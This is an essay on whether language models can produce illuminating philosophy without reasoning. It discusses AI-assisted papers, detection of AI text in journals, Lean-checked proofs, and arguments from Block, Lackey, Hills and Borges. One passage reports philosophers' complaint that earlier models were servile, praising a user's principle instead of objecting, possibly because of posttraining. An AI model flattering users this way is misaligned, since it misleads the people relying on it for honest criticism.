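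The case is even harder to use as support for the premise that the producer did not reason. Recent Claude models can write long chains of thought. The collaboration also had intermediate steps, because Goldstein corrected errors in Claude's text and the later text depended on those corrections. If the producer was Goldstein and Claude together, then the producer reasoned in the full sense, because Goldstein did. If it was Claude alone, the published text does not establish whether the producer reasoned.

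Goldstein's comparison with a PhD student is a little generous to Claude. A student who has drafted a paper on her supervisor's thesis can usually defend it at a conference without him, which is a large part of why people think she has thought it through. A finished article does not show whether its writer could defend it. One master's student whom Meng and colleagues interviewed found in 2025 that a model defended its own argument for free will badly.

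Goldstein has since drawn a much larger conclusion. *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Kaufman 2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes a comment of his that begins "AIs can now do philosophy." The article supports a more modest claim, that an AI can do most of the writing and some of the arguing for a publishable paper if a philosopher supplies the thesis and catches the mistakes. That is still far more than GPT-3 could do in 2020.

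### What users report

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers about how they think and whether language models help. The philosophers generally did not find these earlier models useful, and found them too neutral, too servile and not curious enough. The paper attributes these complaints to the models having little selfhood (memory, beliefs and consistency) and little initiative (curiosity and a readiness to raise matters unasked).

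Servility would matter in a philosophical conversation because a servile model would praise a philosopher's principle and offer more reasons for it instead of raising an objection. Suppose a philosopher is inclined to think that lying is always wrong, and tries the idea out on a colleague. The colleague asks what she would say to a murderer who wants to know where her friend is hiding. She now has to give up the principle, restrict it or accept an unpleasant consequence, and whichever she chooses, she will understand her own view better.

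These complaints are mainly about models as partners in discussion. A text can teach philosophy without the missing qualities. An encyclopaedia article on lying is neutral, has no record of its readers and contains no questions, but a student can still learn from it that some philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. So the interviews are fairly good evidence that philosophers rarely gained insight from talking to the models of the time, but they do not rule out that a system without beliefs or curiosity could produce an illuminating text. Some of the models' servility probably came from posttraining, since the people who rank responses tend to like agreement.

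The interviews predate reasoning models. In December 2024, Rebecca Lowe, who has a PhD in philosophy from King's College London, wrote about o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) takes its title from her verdict. She wrote that talking to the model, if one used it properly, was like talking to somebody who had studied philosophy seriously and thought hard about it. She said that many of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much less philosophical, and many others much more so.

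Lowe's report differs from the interviews in nearly every respect, so it is hard to say what accounts for her enthusiasm. She used a stronger model, she was one person who had chosen to write about it, and she may have been better at prompting. She was also judging the level of the conversation, and a conversation can be highly philosophical without changing either party's views or giving them new arguments. Like the marks philosophers gave GPT-4.5, her praise shows that a competent reader can rate a model's philosophy highly, which makes it more likely that such readers sometimes learn from it.

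Some philosophers are open to the idea but unimpressed by the results. One contributor to the discussion under Kaufman's post considered it an open empirical question whether AI systems would ever produce texts as good as *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, but was sure that they could not yet. This seems right, but most philosophers never write anything that good either, and their readers still learn from them. Even a bad essay can contain one good objection, which is enough to support the separation claim.

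Another common objection is that AI can only put old ideas into new words. Svensson replies by asking who among us can claim to have had an entirely new idea. She points out that much philosophical work consists of interpretation, analysis, compilation and survey. Her reply is effective against anyone who demands complete novelty from a machine but not from a colleague. An output can also be illuminating without being new to everyone. But a survey that only saves a philosopher research time has not yet given them any new understanding of its subject.

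### A system built to keep its arguments

Goldstein steered his model by hand, but Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system in which AI does more of the steering. Clay (2026) explains in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that the system coordinates separate AI tasks that look into sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an overall answer to a philosophical question. It saves the results so that later inquiries can use, challenge and extend them. Clay and Ontiveros aim to provide philosophy on demand, fast enough to inform important decisions. Their working prototype currently covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

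The unusual part is how Pensatura records an argument. Each entry contains the premises, the conclusion and an explicit claim about how the premises support the conclusion. That support claim can have grounds of its own and face objections of its own. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to train a model that might be able to suffer, merely for entertainment. An entry might look like this:

1. It is wrong to cause suffering merely for entertainment.
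2. Training this model merely for entertainment might cause suffering.
3. So it is wrong to train this model merely for entertainment.

The support claim would be that if it is wrong to cause something, it is also wrong to do what might cause it. An objector could accept both premises and dispute this claim. For example, driving to the cinema might injure a pedestrian, but few people think it is wrong to drive there. A reader could easily miss the step from "might cause" to "wrong" in an ordinary essay, and an entry in this format makes it easier to notice.

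Pensatura also uses Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. If we add the support claim as a premise and translate everything into Lean, the program can confirm that the conclusion follows. But it cannot determine whether suffering for entertainment is wrong, whether the model might suffer, or whether the translation preserves the original meaning of "might". The prototype assesses probabilities separately, presumably to help with premises that nobody can prove.

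If Pensatura works as planned, it will be an awkward example for anyone who wants to show that philosophical insight needs no reasoning. Clay and Ontiveros want its conclusions to stay connected to their grounds. A system whose answers depended on its stored arguments would reach them through intermediate steps, and so would reason in the thin sense. It might still not reason in the full sense, because a system can store the statement that certain premises support a conclusion without taking them to support it, just as a logic textbook can contain that statement. An illuminating answer from Pensatura could therefore support the weaker version of the separation claim but not the stronger one.

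Such an answer would have one advantage over the Claude article as evidence, because if a user only typed in a question, the good ideas in the answer could not have come from the user's thesis or corrections. Clay and Ontiveros would deserve some credit for the format, but the format does not supply the arguments. So far they have described what the prototype contains and what they hope it will do, but not whether a philosopher has learned anything from its answers.

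### How much published philosophy involves AI

Goldstein disclosed what he did, but many others probably do not. Maximilian Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, often felt that the recent philosophy he was reading sounded like AI, so he decided to measure how common this was. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance and that the share is rising. He warns that the figure depends on the detection software and on the threshold set for false positives, which are human texts that the software wrongly flags as AI.

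The threshold can make a substantial difference. Let F be the share of papers that a detector flags, s the share of AI-assisted papers that it catches, and q the share of purely human papers that it flags by mistake. If p is the true share of AI-assisted papers, then

F = sp + q(1 − p), and so p = (F − q) / (s − q).

Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 12% of all papers and catches 80% of the AI-assisted ones. If it also flags 1% of human-written papers, the true share of AI-assisted papers is about 14%. If it flags 5% of them, the true share is about 9%. A stricter threshold flags fewer human-written papers but usually misses more AI-assisted ones. An error in either the detection rate or the false-positive rate can shift the estimate by several points, though only a very bad detector would flag 12% of papers when almost none were AI-assisted.

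Even a perfectly accurate figure would be weak evidence of insight, because detectors examine wording rather than ideas. They would miss a philosopher who takes a brilliant objection from a model and writes it up in her own words, and they might flag one who thinks of the objection herself and asks a model to improve her English. The use of AI can also spread for reasons unrelated to its ideas, since it saves time and academics are under pressure to publish.

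Publication may not make the 12% better evidence, because referees and editors approved whole papers, and the author may have supplied everything that made a paper worth publishing. Few submissions that look machine-written seem to be much good. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who edits a journal, said that he had suspected about a dozen papers of being AI-written and found only one promising enough to send to a referee, though he believes that a largely AI-composed paper could be worthwhile. Another commenter had reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially comma-separated lists of terms.

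Easwaran could count only the papers that made him suspicious, though, and bad writing often causes suspicion. He might have missed a good paper written by a model, so his one in twelve doesn't measure how often machine-written philosophy succeeds. In one case he recognised the signs only after the referee had written comments, and he apologised to the referee.

In the comments under Kaufman's post, a reader who signs as "Roger of Invisible America" argued at length that AI could change how philosophers work without being a philosopher, much as libraries and logical notation have done. Another reader ran the comment through the detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated but did not flag a sample of other comments. Roger neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written it. He replied that the result would at most establish something about how the text was produced, and would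 not make any sentence in it false or any inference in it fail. This is correct, but the result does not make any sentence illuminating either, and nobody in the discussion said that they had learned something from the comment.

### Correct results and understanding in mathematics

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm that a machine's result is correct before anyone understands it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the manuscripts that OpenAI released that October come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said that the results without one could contain errors. A program can check every step of a Lean proof, so people don't have to follow it, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

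Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, has remarked on how hard the manuscripts are to read. A proof that experts can barely read may convince them beyond doubt that a theorem is true but give them very little idea why.

A small example shows the difference. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A program could confirm this for the first million cases, and a reader of its report would have excellent grounds for believing the formula but no idea why it holds. Arranging stones on a table shows why. One stone makes a 1 × 1 square. Three more, laid in an L along two sides, make a 2 × 2 square, and another five make a 3 × 3 square. In general, the L around an n × n square needs n stones along each of two sides and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1, the next odd number. Anyone who sees this understands why the sums are squares, and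 could probably work out something similar for cubes.

Mathematicians met the problem on a larger scale in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Later checks have left no serious doubt that the theorem is true, but many mathematicians were disappointed that the proof did not explain why four colours are enough in a way they could understand.

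Philosophy rarely has anything like a theorem to check, but it may have results of a kind. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. For instance, behaviourism holds that being in pain is a matter of how one behaves or is disposed to behave. Philosophers know that this view has trouble accounting for Hilary Putnam's super-spartans, imagined people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this work because much of it consists of trying objections to a view until one succeeds.

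Suppose a machine did this and correctly reported that a certain objection defeats a certain version of behaviourism. A philosopher who trusted the report would have a result, but she would understand it only if the report also let her see how the objection works. The super-spartans example does this by making it easy to imagine pain without any of the usual behaviour. An unreadable objection might be sound without helping anyone understand the problem. If she spent a month reconstructing it and wrote it up clearly, her colleagues would learn from her text, and it would be hard to say how much of their understanding they owed to the machine.

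Reinforcement learning also suits mathematics better than philosophy, because developers can grade mathematical answers automatically. A mathematician who works in AI wrote in the same discussion that the closest substitute in philosophy was to have a second model judge the answers. The mathematician's impression was that this helps only a little, because models evaluate informal writing about as well as they produce it. Cooper and colleagues' finding that models from 2025 judged philosophical objections less reliably than people did is consistent with that impression. Even in mathematics, automatic grading rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't specifically train models to write proofs that people can learn from.

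A correct proof also does not show where its ideas came from. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Svensson reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with the help of ChatGPT, says that OpenAI's system had stored his unfinished work and that the company's team could have seen it. This has led to a legal dispute. Checking the proof in Lean could not settle the dispute, because a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they want to know how much of an illuminating argument a model worked out for itself, and they do not have a Lean proof to confirm that the argument is correct.

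## Arguments over whether a text's value depends on how it was produced

Many philosophers think that a good philosophical argument, like a proof in Lean, is good no matter who or what came up with it. Others think that a philosophical text is worth reading partly because a person thought it through. If that were true of everything valuable in philosophy, no text by a machine could be illuminating, and the first premise of the case for the separation claim would be false.

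### Judging an argument by its origin

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither condition depends on its author. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin without examining the reasons for it. Suppose a tobacco company pays a statistician to look for errors in a study of smoking. If he finds one, anyone who knows enough statistics can confirm it. But a reader who can't follow the statistics has to rely on his word, and the company's money is a good reason to distrust it. So judging a claim by its origin is often sensible for readers who can't examine the reasons themselves, though it is a mistake for those who can.

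In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that literary critics should not judge a poem by what its author intended. This seems to favour machine-written texts, since a model may have no intentions, but Wimsatt and Beardsley still accepted that a poem comes from someone's mind. They also made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader works out what the sender meant. Philosophy seems to fall between poems and practical messages. Readers of Kant spend a lot of time working out what he meant, but they can also learn from an argument in his text that he never intended.

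In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt apply the idea to philosophy journals. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal, and the reviewers and editors all accept it before reading his cover letter explaining how it came about. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should publish it. They would say the same if Bob had pressed keys at random for half an hour, or if his laptop had produced the paper while falling down a flight of stairs.

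A laptop falling down a staircase does not reason, unlike Bob's sleeping brain, which may have. If readers learned something from the resulting paper, it would be an illuminating text produced without reasoning. The example therefore supports the idea that both premises of the argument can be true of the same text, but it is not evidence that they ever are, because the paper's excellence is an assumption. Eva and colleagues make the same assumption about AI. They define an excellent paper as original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, and argue that if AI can write one, journals should strongly consider publishing it.

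One objection is that journals also help universities identify good philosophers, which is partly why *Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored work after publishing Goldstein's article. Eva and colleagues reply that people would still want something like journals even if nobody needed a job. This seems right, but the dispute is only about what journals are for.

### Learning from someone who does not believe it

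Another objection is that nobody can learn from a model because it does not believe what it writes. A well-known example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey counts against this. A devout creationist who teaches biology at a primary school considers it her duty to teach what the best evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they now know this, even though their teacher doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

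If Lackey is right, people can gain knowledge from a source that lacks the relevant belief, as long as what it tells them is reliable. But the teacher in Lackey's example is reliable because she considered which view the evidence supports and decided to teach it, which is fully reasoning. So even if the pupils' knowledge doesn't depend on her belief, the example doesn't show that it is independent of her reasoning.

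Eva and colleagues use a similar case to answer the charge that models are indifferent to truth. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was justified and true, but it was not knowledge. Eva and colleagues ask us to imagine that Gettier only wanted tenure and did not care whether his conclusion was true. His readers would have learned just as much, because they can see for themselves that Smith got lucky. But even this Gettier would have had to construct a case in which a justified belief is true only by luck, and that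 presumably took some reasoning.

Pupils who take their teacher's word that humans evolved know that it is true, but they may have no idea why biologists think so. Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, argues that understanding why something is true requires more than a reliable informant. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Someone who only has a trusted friend's word for it may know that the act is wrong but be unable to do any of this. An explanation can help, but she still has to work out for herself how the reasons support the conclusion.

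An illuminating text gives its reader understanding, so if Hills is right, the reader always has to reason. This doesn't show that the writer need not reason, because illumination may require both of them to do so. Hills's view is therefore not enough on its own to defend the separation claim.

The defence also gives the text too much credit if the reader does nearly all the thinking. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, compares the GPT-3 model of Daniel Dennett to a caged parrot. Someone who wonders what it means to be unfree might look at the parrot and realise that it can mean being limited by the will of others. The parrot knows nothing about human freedom, and the connection between the bird and the thought is random. Chiodo thinks the same is true of the model's remark that one kind of freedom is not being physically constrained.

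But the remark differs from the parrot because competent readers will all find the same distinction in it, whereas people who look at a parrot will probably each have a different thought. The remark's distinction is banal, but a text could contain a better one. A reader who only has to follow the text gets the distinction from it. If she has to complete or repair the distinction, as Cooper and colleagues found with vague objections, some of it is her own work.

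She also can't check everything in most philosophical texts. If an essay on lying reports what Kant wrote to a critic, or how people answered a survey, she has to trust the report or look it up. For such claims she is like Lackey's pupils, and the source's reliability matters a great deal.

### The comparison with a cure for a deadly disease

The journal *Ethics* does not allow AI tools to author or co-author submissions, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos objected on Facebook that if a medical journal rejected a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because AI had made it, presumably everyone would think the journal had made a grave error. He asked why philosophy should be different.

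In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom quotes Pinillos and considers a milder case, in which a person remains the author but AI helps with ideas, objections, literature and prose. Bloom argues that if this help makes the paper better and has no substantial drawbacks, refusing it is bad scholarship, like choosing the second-best statistical test. He explains "better" by imagining experts who compare versions written with and without AI, not knowing which is which.

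A patient can benefit from a pill without knowing how it works, but nobody benefits from an argument about free will without understanding it. This difference makes the reader's understanding important, but it does not support the view that philosophy has to come from a person. Laas, drawing on Jessica Hullman, adds that understanding matters even for a cure, because if nobody understands how a cancer drug discovered by AI works, there is nobody to turn to when something goes wrong with it. Eva and colleagues propose requiring at least one person to sponsor each AI-written paper and vouch for its contents. This would give readers somebody to question, although a sponsor might check the citations and still not understand the argument very well.

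Some of the philosophers who replied to Pinillos compared philosophy to a conversation or a game. One of them would not use AI for their own papers for the same reason they wouldn't look up the answer to today's Wordle puzzle. Bloom answers that figuring things out for oneself is fun, but that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures, and that nobody would respect a cancer researcher who did worse work because it was more enjoyable.

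In the discussion under Kaufman's post, Mitchell-Yellin distinguished a philosophical work's value to the person who creates it from its value to the people who read it, which explains much of this disagreement. An author who lets a model find the argument may lose the understanding she would have gained by finding it herself, even if her readers may lose nothing. The Wordle player is talking about the author and Bloom mostly about the readers, so both could be right. Philosophers would get less out of their own work if machines did it for them, but that doesn't count against the separation claim, which concerns readers. Bloom's blind comparison measures only what readers can find on the page, so it can't settle a dispute with someone who values the process of writing.

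### What authorship tells a reader in advance

Philosophers can't test a new argument about consciousness in a trial, as doctors can test a drug. They have to read it, and they can't read everything. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, bases an argument against AI-written submissions on this limit. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quoted his argument in July 2026. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers with limited time and expertise benefit from evidence about the quality of the evidence in front of them. Expert authorship is some evidence that a text deserves attention, and he thinks this would hold even if a model had written exactly the same words.

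Schwitzgebel also thinks that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities she may not be aware of. An expert who reads a model's draft and agrees with it may accept an approximate word where she would have looked for a better one if she were writing, so her approval is weaker evidence than her own writing.

In the comments, Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters any more whether a person wrote the paper. A commenter calling himself or herself Grumpy Logician disagreed, because published papers vary dramatically in quality even at some of the top journals. A calculation shows what their disagreement depends on. Let a be the chance that a journal accepts a paper that is worth reading, and b the chance that it accepts one that is not. By Bayes' theorem,

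odds that an accepted paper is worth reading = odds before review × a/b.

Suppose that one in five papers by specialists is worth reading, but one in a hundred by machines. The odds before review are 1 to 4 and 1 to 99. If the journal accepts half of the good papers and one in a hundred of the bad ones, a/b is 50. An accepted paper then has a 93% chance of being worth reading if a specialist wrote it, and a 34% chance if a machine did. If the journal instead accepts one in a thousand of the bad papers, the chances are 99% and 83%. So Miller is roughly right if the journal almost never accepts a bad paper, and Grumpy Logician is right if it does so more often.

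These numbers are invented, but one in a hundred may be roughly right. Kenny Easwaran reported in the same comments that someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. His report is second-hand and about mathematics, and the rate could improve quickly. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, so it would weaken if the models caught up.

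It would also be hard to turn into a rule. Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording, objected that nobody can verify that a person wrote a text, so editors would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human. Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* (2026) recounts being impressed by the vivid prose of a viral essay about France, then becoming suspicious and running it through the detector Pangram. Pangram classified 96% of the essay as AI-written, though nobody in its comments section seemed to have noticed.

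A reader who has followed every step of an argument needs much less evidence about its author, but her beliefs about the author can determine whether she gets that far. Meme, a commenter under the Daily Nous post, asked Claude to continue a half-written paper and found some of the reasoning in the result hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's. The same difficult page might therefore help a student who thinks that Kant wrote it, because she keeps trying, but not one who thinks that a model wrote it and gives up. The student's belief would have the same effect even if it were false. Philosophers therefore have a sensible reason not to read most machine-written philosophy, but that reason doesn't show that they would have learned nothing from the texts they skip.

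### Philosophy as the expression of a person

Kaufman has a more fundamental objection. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature than like science, and expresses a philosopher's history, outlook and voice as much as it examines a subject. The origin of a philosopher's ideas is therefore crucial. His main reason is that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia, and theories keep returning after supposedly being refuted. If philosophy will never produce a body of truths that everyone accepts, he argues, its value can't lie in contributing to one.

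In the discussion, David Wallace replied that this is a selection effect. Whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning were once philosophical questions. They moved into the sciences once people had made enough progress on them, so the questions that remain in philosophy are the ones nobody has settled yet.

Another commenter argued that AI could help philosophers find smaller truths, such as that a view has an unexpected consequence. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, for example, but they can agree that a simple version of it would allow a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. If there are truths of this kind, the commenter argued, it is hard to see why AI could not help discover them, and if there are none, philosophy is at best a good game. Kaufman could reject the second claim, since novels are not games even though few people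 read them to learn such truths. The first claim is harder for him to answer, because a text that pointed out the surgeon case would help a reader who had never noticed it understand utilitarianism better, whether or not the text expressed anybody's outlook.

Kaufman's view is most convincing for writers like Marcus Aurelius and Montaigne, whom he mentions in his defence. It matters to readers of the *Meditations* that a Roman emperor was reminding himself, in private notes, that fame is worthless. If the book turned out to be a forgery, they would lose a glimpse of how a very powerful man tried to live, but they would still have the reflection that the people who will remember you are going to die too. A machine-written *Meditations* could likewise give readers a new thought about fame, but no understanding of Marcus.

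A different reply is that people overestimate how much thought lies behind human writing. In *Ghosts and Dolls*, an essay for the magazine The Lamp, Griffiths (2025) compares the dismissal of machine writing with the nineteenth-century prejudice that led the Brontë sisters to publish under men's names. In both cases, people judge texts by the kind of author without reading them. He answers the objection that women think and machines do not by arguing that most human speech and writing is fluent, and that fluent words usually come without deliberation. If real writing requires thought behind each sentence, most human writing does not qualify either.

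A reader's letter to The Lamp objected that the women had inner lives that others refused to recognise, whereas AI systems have no inner life to suppress. This is a good reason not to treat the two prejudices as equally unjust, but it doesn't show that a reader can judge a text without reading it. The fluency argument is weaker when applied to philosophy, because Griffiths's clearest examples of fluency are things like greetings, songs and the talk of a trade. Someone writing a paper on free will, by contrast, usually has to stop and consider whether the conclusion follows, and most people who ask her what she meant by a sentence would expect an answer.

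### The same paragraph by Epicurus and by a model

The following paragraph paraphrases some of what the Greek philosopher Epicurus taught around 300 BC:

> Pleasure is the goal of life, but the greatest pleasure is to be free from pain and worry. Plain food ends hunger as completely as a banquet does. People who cannot do without banquets always have to worry about losing them. So the way to live pleasantly is to learn to be content with plain food.

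Suppose that Epicurus wrote exactly these words, and that a language model also wrote them when somebody asked it about the good life. Suppose also that the model did not get the idea from him, though in practice it almost certainly would.

A reader who wants an argument gets the same one from Epicurus and the model. She can notice that it depends on the difference between enjoying banquets and needing them, and that someone who enjoys them but could happily do without them has nothing to worry about. She can apply the same thought to a large salary, which is the kind of ability Hills expects of someone who understands. She can also object that a banquet may offer pleasures unrelated to ending hunger. The author matters to her only if a sentence puzzles her, because she can look for help in Epicurus's other writings but can ask the model a further question.

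The author matters much more to a reader who wants testimony. When Epicurus recommends plain living, he is reporting on something he tried. He apparently lived mostly on simple food, and once asked a friend for a little pot of cheese so that he could have a feast whenever he liked. In a letter from his last day, he described terrible pain but wrote that his joy in remembering his past conversations with the recipient outweighed it. Laas argues that when Epicurus claims pleasure is the meaning of life, the claim rests on the experience of a being like the reader, which gives her some hope that his solution will work for her too. On this view, the same claim from ChatGPT is a string of words based on patterns in the training data.

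Laas also asks what difference the source makes if the answer satisfies the person who asked. The source matters for testimony because a satisfying answer can be false. But Epicurus is only one witness, and as the founder of a school, he had an interest in advertising its way of life. If the model's paragraph accurately summarised what thousands of people had written about living simply, it might be better evidence than his testimony, but the reader can't tell from the paragraph whether it does. And if she accepts on someone's word that plain food will make her happy, she does not yet understand why it would. The model's lack of experience deprives her of evidence, but its paragraph can still help her understand the subject in other ways.

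Some people may want a companion in thought. Chiodo imagines a person in crisis who must make a critical decision and is struggling with the meaning of free will. The person can consult Dennett, an expert on Dennett's work, or the GPT-3 model trained on it. Dennett is the most original of the three. Chiodo thinks we would choose the expert, even though the model never tires and at first seems at least as useful, because the expert knows what it is like to face such a decision and can share the crisis with us. General advice may not fit a particular case, and an adviser who has lived through something similar is more likely to notice when it doesn't. Chiodo also values the capacity to reflect on one's experience and make sense of it, which she calls meta-sensemaking.

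Some of Chiodo's other arguments are weaker. She contrasts the expert's wide reading with a model whose answers result from Dennett's works alone, but GPT-3 had learned from an enormous range of other texts before the researchers trained it on Dennett. One of the model's answers was that most people don't want any freedom worth having. No expert picked it, and she takes this as a sign that they recognised nonsense from their own experience of life. But the experts were trying to identify Dennett's answer, and the claim isn't nonsense. Erich Fromm's famous book *Escape from Freedom* is about people's wish to be rid of their freedom. Chiodo also infers, partly from the Greek origin of the word "automation", that automated answers are random, but a shop till produces its totals automatically and they aren't random.

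These objections don't refute her point about company. If the person wants to face the decision with somebody who has faced one too, improving the model's text won't provide that. Epicurus can't fully provide it either, since he died about 2,300 years ago and can't ask what the decision is. The model can generate that question, and its reply might show that the person has confused two kinds of freedom. This would be a real gain in understanding, even if the person then wanted to talk it over with a friend.

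## What a process must do to produce good arguments reliably

In Eva and colleagues' example, a laptop falls down the stairs and produces an excellent paper. One such paper would establish the separation claim, but nobody would expect another good paper from a second falling laptop. Language models write passable arguments on most attempts, so they must be doing something the falling laptop didn't do, and that might be reasoning.

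### The odds of hitting on a good argument by chance

Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel* describes a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line. The alphabet has 25 symbols, so there are 25¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰ books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library therefore contains the best possible book of that length on free will, and also a book that refutes it. The librarians have searched for centuries and found mostly gibberish, such as a volume that repeats the letters MCV from the first line to the last. The narrator says a man's chance of finding the book that vindicates his own life is zero.

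In an earlier essay on the same idea, *The Total Library*, Borges (1939) writes that chance would organise such a library and eliminate intelligence. But chance would replace intelligence only in writing the books. A shelf mark that distinguished one book from all the others would have to be about as long as the book itself, so finding the right book would be as hard as writing it.

The numbers are hopeless even for a paragraph. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴¹⁰, strings of 300 tokens. Nobody knows how many of them are good arguments, but suppose that 10¹⁰⁰⁰ are. A blind choice would then find one with a probability of

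10¹⁰⁰⁰ / 10¹⁴¹⁰ = 10⁻⁴¹⁰.

A machine that had tried a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ by now, so it would almost certainly have found no good argument. Even if there were 10¹³⁰⁰ good arguments, the probability would still be 10⁻¹¹⁰.

So something has to select, but it can do so gradually. Spread over 300 tokens, a factor of 10⁴¹⁰ is about 23 per token. A process would close the gap if it narrowed the options by that much at each token, always in the right direction. The right direction depends on the preceding text, since the same word can complete one argument and ruin another. A language model's probabilities narrow the options in this way, and training sets those probabilities. Selection can therefore happen before the writing, during it, or afterwards, when someone discards the bad drafts.

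A process can select without reasoning. A sieve separates gravel from sand without taking steps that depend on the content of earlier ones, so it doesn't reason even in the thin sense. But no obvious property like size or shape separates good arguments from bad ones.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine for which people do all the selecting in advance. Programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. When somebody types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

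Block thinks that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that even knowing how a system would behave in every possible conversation can't settle whether it is intelligent, because that also depends on what goes on inside it. If he is right, a model that defends its argument well against every objection still hasn't shown that it reasoned, although a poor defence is some evidence that it didn't.

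In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. This version is useful for the separation claim because there are no programmers whose reasoning could explain the machine's answers. The machine would exist only by extraordinary luck, but once it existed it would give sensible answers every time. It is therefore at least conceivable that a system could reliably produce good arguments without anyone having reasoned.

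Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) doubts that anyone can dismiss the machine so quickly. If scientists had a program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn it into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them. Even if he is right, the table would not reason in the thin sense while answering, because the rewriting would have worked out its replies beforehand.

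Block himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that nobody could build the machine. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott lets the questioner type up to 500 characters at a time and calculates that the table would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block's reply to the objection is that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

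This is a good reply for Block's purpose, but the objection matters more when we ask how an actual system works. Block says that the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence, and no real system has enough memory. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat Block's machine as a null hypothesis about language models, an assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. Memorisation may well explain some answers. The training texts include hundreds of thousands of academic publications, and a model that has memorised an answer resembles a student who found the answer key online. But a few trillion tokens of training text can't contain ready-made replies to more than a tiny fraction of the prompts people might write. A model that replies sensibly to most of them must be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

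### Design without a reasoner

Natural selection produces eyes and wings without reasoning about optics or flight. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins illustrated how with a program that generates the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The program starts with a random string of 28 characters, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target line, and repeats the process from that copy. One run reached the line in 43 generations, although 26 letters and a space can form about 10⁴⁰ strings of that length.

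Dawkins' program discovered nothing, as he acknowledged, because he had put the target sentence into it. Natural selection has no target, but animals that see slightly better leave more offspring on average, and the improvements accumulate. The search for a good argument is more like the evolution of eyes, because a philosopher who already had the argument would not need to search for it.

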